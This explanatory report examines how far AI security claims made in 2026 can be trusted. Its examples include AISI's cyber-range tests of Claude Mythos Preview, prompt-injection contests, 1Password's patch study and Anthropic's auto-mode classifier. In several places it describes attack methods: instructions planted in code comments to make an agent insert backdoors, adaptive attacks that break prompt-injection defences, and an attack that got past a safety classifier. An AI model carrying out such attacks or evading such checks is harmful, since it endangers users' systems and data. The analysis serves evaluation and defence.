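# Credibility of AI security evaluations in 2026 and the case for transparency norms

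## What is a security claim about an AI system, and who makes and checks it?

A security claim about an AI system is a public statement about how well the system attacks, helps people defend, or resists attack. Developers, the organisations that train AI models, publish such claims when they release a model. Security companies publish them about their own products and about other firms' models. Most are stated as a number, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solved or the share of attacks that got through. Outsiders disputed several of these numbers in 2026.

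The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. A developer or customer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it read email, run commands or edit code on someone's behalf. A security failure in an agent can do damage directly because the agent can take actions as well as produce text.

### Three claims under one word

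A claim about attack is that a model can find flaws in other people's software or break into their networks. A claim about defence is that a model helps find and fix such flaws, or catch intruders. A claim about resistance is that outsiders cannot easily turn the model, or a product that runs on it, against its users. In the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same categories: thwarting attacks that use AI, defending with AI, and securing AI systems.

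A security claim can be about how well a model attacks systems, how useful it is to a defender, or how well it resists attack itself, and none of these implies another. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in a British government test. The test did not include repairing the network or any attempt to hijack the model, so it did not measure the model's usefulness to a defender or its resistance to attack.

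An agent that is excellent at fixing bugs can still be manipulated. If an attacker plants an instruction in a code comment, the agent may read it while working and insert a backdoor instead of a repair. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads pass for the user's own. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, included scenarios of this sort in a public contest, and 2.51% of the attempts against coding agents succeeded. Skill at repair also does not imply skill at attack, because patching a known flaw is a different job from chaining dozens of steps across a network.

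A program can resist attack without being capable. One that refuses every request is very hard to hijack, but it is useless. Among working models, too, resistance does not closely track capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each of 13 models with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This is indirect evidence, because the sample is small and science questions are a poor stand-in for hacking skill. It is consistent with the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), which warns that a model can do well on security tasks without being secure.

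Capability and security sometimes go together, but they need separate tests. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for both. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions.

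### From a test run to a headline

The test of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a good example because AISI was fairly open about its choices. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In a cyber range, the model attacks a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all.

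The choice of tasks matters a great deal because easy tasks make every model look good and very hard ones hide the differences between models. Tasks that have been public for some time also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read and write) per attempt on the ranges. Results were still improving at that limit. Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that whoever spends more money on tokens gets a better result. The published score therefore depends partly on AISI's token budget, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised it.

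AISI ran the range ten times. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, then has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to grade because the model either produces the flag or does not.

The evaluator then summarizes the attempts in a figure. Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, it succeeded 73% of the time. All of these figures are correct, so a writer can choose among them to alarm or reassure readers. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and by the usual statistics, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%.

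AISI published its figures in a blog post. A developer would normally put them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards (some developers call it a model card or model report). The question format chosen for a test can change what such a document shows. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from outside computer security. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, so a reader of the system card would have concluded that nothing had changed. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the test's maker, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

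Press reports come last. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used the word "unprecedented" in its headline, though AISI's post does not. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* kept the most important condition, "weakly defended". Tom Quinn, on the news site Digit, wrote of the same test that the jury was still out. The figure changed a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. With so few runs, two equally good versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least as much as the two results did, in either direction, in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version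 also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, a range no model had completed before, so a real improvement seems likely. Whether or not the model improved, the name "Mythos Preview" without a version does not identify what AISI tested.

Tests of resistance go through the same steps, but the result also depends on how good the attackers are. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew 464 participants and had a prize pool of $40,000. Participants wrote hidden instructions for 41 scenarios, and an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user. Most scenarios used two graders. One was a program that checked the agent's actions. The other scored the reply from 0 to 10 against set criteria, and the attack passed if every score exceeded 7. The organisers took this threshold from earlier contests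 and did not tune it on the new data.

The main measure in such tests is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on the denominator. In one such test, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for grading and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of attempts, the denominator Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% of graded submissions. Evaluators can also measure the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, or collect attacks that have already worked against at least one model and replay them against every model.

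| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35.1% | 100% |
| Replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the contest on all three measures. Still, a buyer would get a very different impression of it from "attackers fail 99.5% of the time" than from "attackers got through in 13 of 37 scenarios."

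### Who makes the claims and who checks them

Developers make most of the claims and have an obvious interest in the result. The model publisher, the organisation that releases a model for others to use, is often the developer, but it can be a different organisation, particularly when it releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. People who download a model can run it in their own harness and without the publisher's safeguards, so a published attack success rate may describe a set-up that few of them use.

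Security companies sell defences and testing, which gives them a commercial reason to publish alarming figures about other firms' models and reassuring ones about their own products. Some also work for developers. A commissioned evaluation is a test by an outside body that the developer chose and paid; an independent evaluation is a test by a body that the developer neither pays nor directs. Many cases fall between the two. The developer Reflection describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and it also co-sponsors a Gray Swan contest in which its model Beam is one of the targets. Gray Swan also ran the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. AISI and several developers sponsored that contest, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper with staff of AISI and CAISI. These ties don't make the ranking wrong, and participants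 saw the models under random names, which protects against one sort of bias. But companies whose models were being tested helped to design the scenarios.

Companies that make security claims also help choose the standards used to check them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes a risk classification that the two companies drew up and that is now part of a safety leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm.

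Government institutes are the main checkers that developers do not pay. They include AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An international network links these two with institutes in eight other jurisdictions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July.

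Governments have interests of their own. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the centre's tasks (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). An Associated Press story of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Later that month, however, the centre used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comment on draft guidance.

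Academics, non-profit groups and individual researchers do much of the remaining checking, usually with less access, and the press reports the results to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given what AISI and CAISI have published, but it is closer to the truth for most claims that a customer will see.

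### Three questions for judging a claim

*Does the test match the claim?* AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, which the test supports. The prompt injection contest gave attackers information that real attackers seldom have, since they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A resistance test can also be too easy if the evaluator tries a fixed list of known attacks, because a good score then shows resistance only to those attacks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the particular system's defenses, is a harder and more realistic test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a main reason for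 holding contests among human attackers.

*Were all relevant results reported?* Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that changes readers' impression. AISI disclosed in April that Mythos Preview had failed on "Cooling Tower", and added that the failure showed little about attacks on industrial equipment because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. If AISI had left out the failure, the rest of its post would still have been true. Readers usually can't detect such an omission from the document alone.

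*Can an outsider check them?* Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general release, so most people could not check AISI's result themselves. Dziemian and colleagues released their test software and 95 of the attacks, and gave the full data to AISI and CAISI. They also offer to run the complete set on request. Even with full access, a repeated test will seldom give the same number. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, many failed the second time. If an outsider's figure differs from the published one, that is a reason to compare the details of the two tests. Until someone has done so, the difference is weak evidence of misreporting.

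## What went wrong with 1Password's study of AI-written security patches?

On 6 August 2026, 1Password, a company that sells password managers, launched a research unit called Off-by-1 Labs with a study of how well AI models repair security flaws. By its count, only 26.0% of the models' patches (code changes meant to remove a flaw) fixed the flaw without changing anything else in the program. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running large programmes to repair widely used software with AI. Within six weeks, two critics had published rebuttals. Most of their objections hold up, but some imply that the models did even worse than 1Password reported, and others that the models could have done much better.

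### Six hard flaws and 6,480 patches

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested whether two models could repair six real flaws in open-source software. One was "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that lets an ordinary user take control of the machine. The others were in Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on the fixes. Each official fix also had to involve several files, functions or code paths. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, who headed the lab, said the team wanted flaws serious enough that a defender in a hurry would turn to a language model. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, little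 can be concluded from the results about routine repairs.

The study tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked in three modes, in which it wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored freely. For each flaw, the team wrote nine prompts that differed in tone, in instructions and in whether the information in them was correct. The team collected 20 patches for every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per model and flaw and 6,480 in all. It discarded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and graded the remaining 6,080.

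According to the blog post that accompanies the paper, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Only 4.5% of patches added a new flaw, so about 49% of all patches left the original flaw in place without adding another.

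More than a third of the patches that did close the vulnerability were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to an unsafe component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input rather than replacing the component, as a proper fix would have done. Neutralising characters may stop the demonstrated attack but leave the program open to a differently worded one.

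### Models grading models

The team let the models grade the study's 6,080 patches, which is understandable given how long expert review would have taken. At half an hour per patch, it would have required about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work for one person. Each automated attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 for ChatGPT and $2.81 for Claude, or about $16,000 for the whole study.

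Both models graded each patch, and the model that had written it worked from a separate prompt with no memory of the job. The published figures average the two grades. Mierczuk and colleagues did this because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. Averaging is a sensible precaution against lenient self-grading, but it doesn't help with mistakes that both models tend to make. If a model leaves a security hole open because it failed to detect it, it will probably miss the hole when grading too, and another model with similar training may also miss it. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) quotes a passage in which Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a patch properly often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, a model that writes a clean fix about a quarter of the time is unlikely to be a good judge of patches.

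The team compared the automated grades with its own human review, and they matched 65.9% of the time. Davi Ottenheimer draws attention to this number in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) and concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That is fair as a rough description, but it doesn't establish how far off the reported 26.0% rate of clean fixes is. The grading scale has five values, and some mismatches don't affect that rate, such as when a grader confuses "did not fix the flaw" with "did not fix the flaw and added another". Mistakes in opposite directions also partly cancel out. If all the mismatches went one way, the true rate could be as low as zero or as high as about 60%.

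The pipeline singled out patches for human review when the two models disagreed on them. If the humans' sample included many of these, the graders would look worse than they were on the whole set.

### Errors that flattered the models

The answer key for Copy Fail was wrong. The team had told the graders to treat the maintainers' fix as correct, but that fix contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected in their next change to the code. A model that made the same mistake therefore matched the key.

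1Password found this out itself by comparing the rewritten functions with the corrected fix, a mechanical check that needs no AI judge. As Ottenheimer recounts on flyingpenguin, the bug was in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches for Copy Fail, and the graders had caught only 24 of these 248 cases. The paper reports all of this about twenty pages in, and acknowledges there that the bug is almost entirely missing from its published rate of new flaws.

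The 4.5% figure is about 274 of the 6,080 patches. As a rough correction, adding the 224 that the graders missed gives 498, or 8.2%. If the graders had already marked down some of the 224 for another new flaw, the corrected figure lies between 4.5% and 8.2%. The correction covers only one bug in one of the six programs, and nobody has published a similar count for the rest.

The effect on the headline figures is smaller. In the worst case for the models, the graders passed all 224 patches as clean fixes. Reclassifying them as failed or harmful would lower the clean-fix rate from 26.0% to 22.3% and raise the failed-or-harmful share from 53.9% to 57.6%.

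A similar problem arose with Chrome, where the flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. Among patches that took the right general approach, between 38.5% and 41.9% moved the mistake into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean. This also makes the 26.0% too high.

Ottenheimer's most serious charge is that the study's authors knew their figures were wrong when they published them, which he argues meets the European Commission's definition of disinformation. His own evidence weakens this charge, because both of the specific grading errors he describes make the models look better than they were. A company that set out to scare readers about AI patches would have corrected those errors and published the worse numbers. He has a much stronger case when he complains that 1Password put the 26.0% in the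 abstract and the blog post, but the 65.9% and the kernel bug only in the later pages.

### Conditions that held the models back

The other rebuttal, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits on 15 September, criticised the study from the opposite direction. According to Wheeler's summary in a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, 1Password used some prompts that instructed the models to apply the wrong fix or not to test their work. It also left the models' reasoning effort at the default instead of the highest setting.

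1Password included misleading prompts on purpose. Developers do pass on mistaken diagnoses and stick with default settings, and it is useful to know what happens when they do. But the 26.0% average clean-fix rate pools nine prompts, so it depends on how many of them are misleading, which the researchers decided. The rate was about 15% when prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix, compared with 31%, according to 1Password, when the information was correct. A team testing the same models on the same six flaws would have reported the lower rate if it had used only misleading prompts, and the higher rate if it had used none.

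Trail of Bits reported a very different result: 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the attack that came with the flaw, leaving out cases where the model appeared to have used the official fix. Trail of Bits warns that this is far too generous as a success rate, because a patch can block one attack without repairing the flaw. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes research at Northwestern University that measured this gap on 112 other bugs. The newest Claude model in that study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix only about 61% of the time. If the same proportion held for Trail of Bits' 86%, about 58% of the patches would pass such tests. This is only an illustration, since the bugs were different, and 1Password's harder flaws would probably lower the figure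 further.

Most of the distance between the two sides comes from what they count as success.

| What counts as success | Share of patches | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch blocks the supplied attack | 86% (of 3,067) | Trail of Bits, as summarised by Wheeler |
| It closes the flaw, with or without side effects | 46.1% (of 6,080) | 1Password, adding two categories |
| It closes the flaw and changes nothing else | 26.0% (of 6,080) | 1Password |
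| It fixes the underlying flaw robustly | 17% | 1Password's page for the lab |

Of these, "closes the flaw and changes nothing else" is closest to what a software maintainer wants, but it is also the hardest to check automatically. The 86% comes from a test that anyone can run but that measures too little. 1Password's 26.0% is an attempt to measure what maintainers want, using graders that are often wrong.

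Other tests in 2026 produced higher rates on broader sets of flaws. PatchBench, which Wheeler also describes, covers 213 repair tasks in C and C++ code and guards against remembered fixes and patches that stop only the sample attack. The best system solved 59% of them. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the best set-ups correctly repaired about 45 of 63 flaws, or 71%, and the weakest about 36. These results are consistent with 1Password's, because its team had picked flaws with complicated fixes, but they show that nobody should quote 26% as the rate at which AI repairs security flaws in general.

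### The missing human baseline

In its August blog post, 1Password said that AI patches still need human review, but its study never measured how well humans write patches. The study used the maintainers' fix as the standard of correctness, so humans scored 100% by definition. Assuming the maintainers' fix is correct is unsafe, because their first attempt to fix Copy Fail also contained a bug.

Ottenheimer's second example is the paper's case study from Patch the Planet, a joint project in which Trail of Bits and OpenAI help open-source maintainers with repairs. The maintainers of one participating project, freenginx, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own fix, which let a remote user crash the program. Ottenheimer concludes on flyingpenguin that the only human success rate in the paper is "zero for two". This is an effective rebuke but a much weaker measurement than anything in 1Password's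 study, since both cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong.

A proper baseline would have given the same six flaws to human programmers under the same limits, then mixed their patches with the models' for reviewers who did not know which was which. That would have been expensive, but there are cheaper ways to make some allowance for human error. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, project maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes that had already passed the automated tests of a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. METR cautions against reading this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

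The study gives people reason to check AI patches for complicated flaws before using them, but without a baseline of human patches, it cannot show whether human patches would be safer, or by how much.

### Who had a stake, and what the press made of it

Both sides had something at stake. 1Password was introducing a research unit, and a striking first result was good publicity. The unit's page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, advertises "security research with scientific rigor" and states that 54% of AI-generated patches fail or do harm. The page does not mention beside this number that it comes from six complex flaws.

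Trail of Bits had more directly at stake. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports 64 proposed code changes in the project's first week, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. 1Password's case study criticised two patches from that project. In its rebuttal, Trail of Bits was therefore defending its own work and its partner's product, and its summary of the post on the Trail of Bits blog also announces two tools for testing and reviewing security fixes. The main complaint in Hussain's (2026) *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* is how little earlier research the 1Password paper cites. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also notes that all three of the paper's authors had last worked there.

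These interests are a reason to check the arguments, which mostly hold up. Anyone can read the prompts to check whether they contain wrong instructions. The kernel bug is in the maintainers' public record. The 86% figure would be the most suspicious item, since it favours OpenAI's models, but Trail of Bits published it with a warning that it overstates success.

The press said much less about the study's conditions. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, left out the number of flaws tested (six) and their complexity, although the article mentions both. CyberScoop also reported that 47% of patches fully fixed a flaw without causing new problems, but the paper's figure is 26.0%. The paper's closest figure to 47% is 46.1%, the share of patches that closed the hole with or without side effects. eSecurity Planet's headline, *1Password Finds AI Security Patches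 Fail More Than Half the Time*, was equally general. Hoodlet was more careful when quoted by IT Brief UK, limiting the 53.9% to cases "when complex patches are required". The criticism was also slow to spread. On 12 October, almost a month after Trail of Bits' rebuttal, Bressers introduced Hoodlet's interview by praising the paper's scientific approach and calling it a breath of fresh air.

### The update of 26 October

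1Password updated the study on 26 October without Hoodlet, whom the company lists as an author of the August version only. The main results are still 26.0%, 20.1% and 53.9%, but much of the framing has changed. In September Ottenheimer had complained that the word "complex" was missing from the blog post's title and its chart's caption. The title now includes the word, and the caption says that the average includes prompts "of mixed correctness" in substance and that results varied considerably between flaws. The paper had also described comments from three people in the industry as "peer review", as Hussain pointed out, and noze's *Model-generated patches* had repeated the term as fact. The post now simply thanks the same three people and others for reviewing the research.

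In its reply to critics, 1Password concedes that the constraints it chose "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce", and suggests testing next whether stronger verification changes the outcome. This at least partly answers Trail of Bits' points about prompts and settings. But 1Password does not address the grading, and still does not mention the 65.9% match with human review or the 248 patches with the kernel bug. It does pass on Anthropic's advice to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them and to leave the final review to experts, which would have improved the study's own grading.

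The two versions also disagree about what the researchers expected. In the August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues write that they expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time, so the 53.9% confirmed their guess. The updated post gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%, so the 26.0% refuted it. Both hypotheses could be true only if between 30% and 33% of patches failed, but the paper presents the failures as expected, while the post presents them as a surprise. The difference doesn't change the counts, but readers usually find a result more credible when it contradicts the researchers' expectations, so it matters which hypothesis the team started with. A dated public record of the hypothesis would have settled this.

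The figures for the effect of good guidance also conflict. Ottenheimer, citing the paper, reports on flyingpenguin that the fix rate was 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The updated post gives 31% and 15% and doesn't explain the difference. The two calculations probably count different prompts as "correct guidance". Either pair of figures can produce the overall 26%, since two prompts in nine at 65% and the rest at 15% average about 26%, as do six in nine at 31% and the rest at 15%. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and 1Password has not confirmed it. It is less likely that the 65.0% includes fixes with side effects and the 31% does not, because the two low figures should then differ as well, and they are nearly identical. In both versions the fix rate is lower with wrong guidance, but the gap is about 50 percentage points in one and 16 in the other.

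1Password released its software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded, which gives outsiders a good starting point for settling such questions. Few companies that publish an alarming number release this much material. Ottenheimer took his count of the kernel bug from the study's own pages, and he notes that anyone can repeat it with the released data.

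## What does an attack success rate of zero show?

The day after 1Password launched its study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a much more comforting result: an outside evaluator tried 720 times to hijack the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with hidden instructions and never succeeded. Anthropic used this and other results to justify changing the agent's default. Until then, Claude Code had asked users to approve its actions. They approved 97% of the requests, so many were probably clicking without reading. From 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a program called a classifier, instead of the user, sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Auto mode also scans what the agent reads for planted instructions.

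The evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, the equivalent mode in the company's Codex agent, 5.83% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but calls it independent.

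### How low a rate 720 failures can establish

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, roughly 3/n. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%, or one success in 240.

But the attempts probably weren't independent. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack the next nine times. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 observations and the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%. A result of zero doesn't show where, because that depends on how successes cluster within scenarios, and there were no successes to examine.

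Both bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that users will face. Nobody can draw such a sample, since attackers keep inventing new attacks. Even a random sample could miss a type of attack that works, and an attacker needs only one. If one type in a hundred worked every time, a random sample of 72 types would miss it about half the time (0.99^72 ≈ 0.48).

### How much of the zero is due to auto mode

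Trajectory Labs also tested the three Claude models with auto mode off and no other safeguards. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which is 2 of the 2,160 attempts (720 per model). Auto mode therefore had about two attacks to stop. Even if it had done nothing, a second set of runs would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of no successes.

The test contains much better evidence that OpenAI's Auto-review safeguard works, even though the safeguard looks worse in the headline comparison. Of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 (19.03%) succeeded without Auto-review and 42 succeeded with it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

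The zero is mainly a result about the models, and Anthropic comes close to acknowledging this. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, leaving out the protections in each company's browser products, so Anthropic writes that the results "should be viewed as a measurement of the underlying model". The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. The evaluation therefore shows that attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 work poorly on its successors, whereas someone who wanted to attack Opus 5 would tune on Opus 5 itself.

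Anthropic's article also describes two tests of the classifier itself, and neither produced a zero. In one, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command during a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In the other, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. That warning is fair, and the zero should not be taken as a rate for real traffic either.

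### A successful attack on auto mode

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an adaptive attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, had succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the variant. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", meaning that it did not regard the finding as a vulnerability to fix. The company considered auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. It said that users who want real protection should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network connections. In early September, Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves without asking, but did not claim that the change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

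Rehberger's figures need to be read as carefully as Anthropic's. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and four in five with one from about 28% to 99%. Rehberger noted that the samples were small and that he had not measured a general attack success rate, but Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, gave only the top figure, 80%. These success rates also apply only to someone who already has this attack, and finding it may have taken a skilled researcher a long time.

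Both reports can be true, since Rehberger's attack was not one of the 72 scenarios. It may also fall outside the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Three days after his post, Willison accepted a reader's point that the model had never followed planted instructions, so this was not a classic prompt injection. Anthropic's claim about prompt injection therefore holds on a literal reading, even though the attack can give an attacker control of a user's computer.

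The test does not support the looser claims that Anthropic's staff made around it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes one employee saying at a conference in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After Anthropic's article was published, another joked that it should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described a type of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. Anthropic's article is more cautious. It acknowledges that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk", and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

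Rehberger also observed a few runs in which Claude noticed the compromise and tried to end it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An attack success rate cannot capture these events.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The gap between Anthropic's result and Rehberger's has a precedent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

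The original tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead tried an attack, observed how the defended system reacted, revised it and tried again. Software did this for some of the tests, and human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences added reminders or markers to the text that the model reads. The standard attacks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. Attacks that the researchers' software had revised repeatedly succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

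These numbers aren't a forecast for auto mode. The researchers gave themselves large amounts of computing power and, for some attacks, access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for Claude. They asked whether a defence can be broken at all and chose not to consider the resources required. They also tested each defence alone, whereas Anthropic combines a resistant model with a scanner and a classifier. But the paper shows that a near-zero rate against fixed attacks did not predict how the same defence would do against people trying to beat it.

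Anthropic knew this work well. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's main authors, works there, and the auto mode article lists him as a contributor. The evaluation Anthropic commissioned falls between the two kinds of test. The scenarios were new to Anthropic, so it could not have trained on them, and somebody had refined the attacks, but for a different model. An adaptive evaluation would have let Trajectory Labs keep revising its attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

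### Why a rate needs an attempt count and a surface

Real attackers can often try more than once, and a small success rate per attempt can grow into a large one over many attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. The rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 upgrades according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If the attempts are independent, 2.0% corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 13% of cases.

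The assumption is doubtful here too. Some scenarios may be easy to attack and others close to impossible, in which case most successes would come early and further attempts would add little. At the extreme, every attempt would succeed on the same 2% of cases, and the single-attempt rate would also be 2.0%. So if later attempts are no better than the first, the single-attempt rate is between 0.13% and 2.0%. Only a published figure for one attempt could show where in that fifteenfold range it falls.

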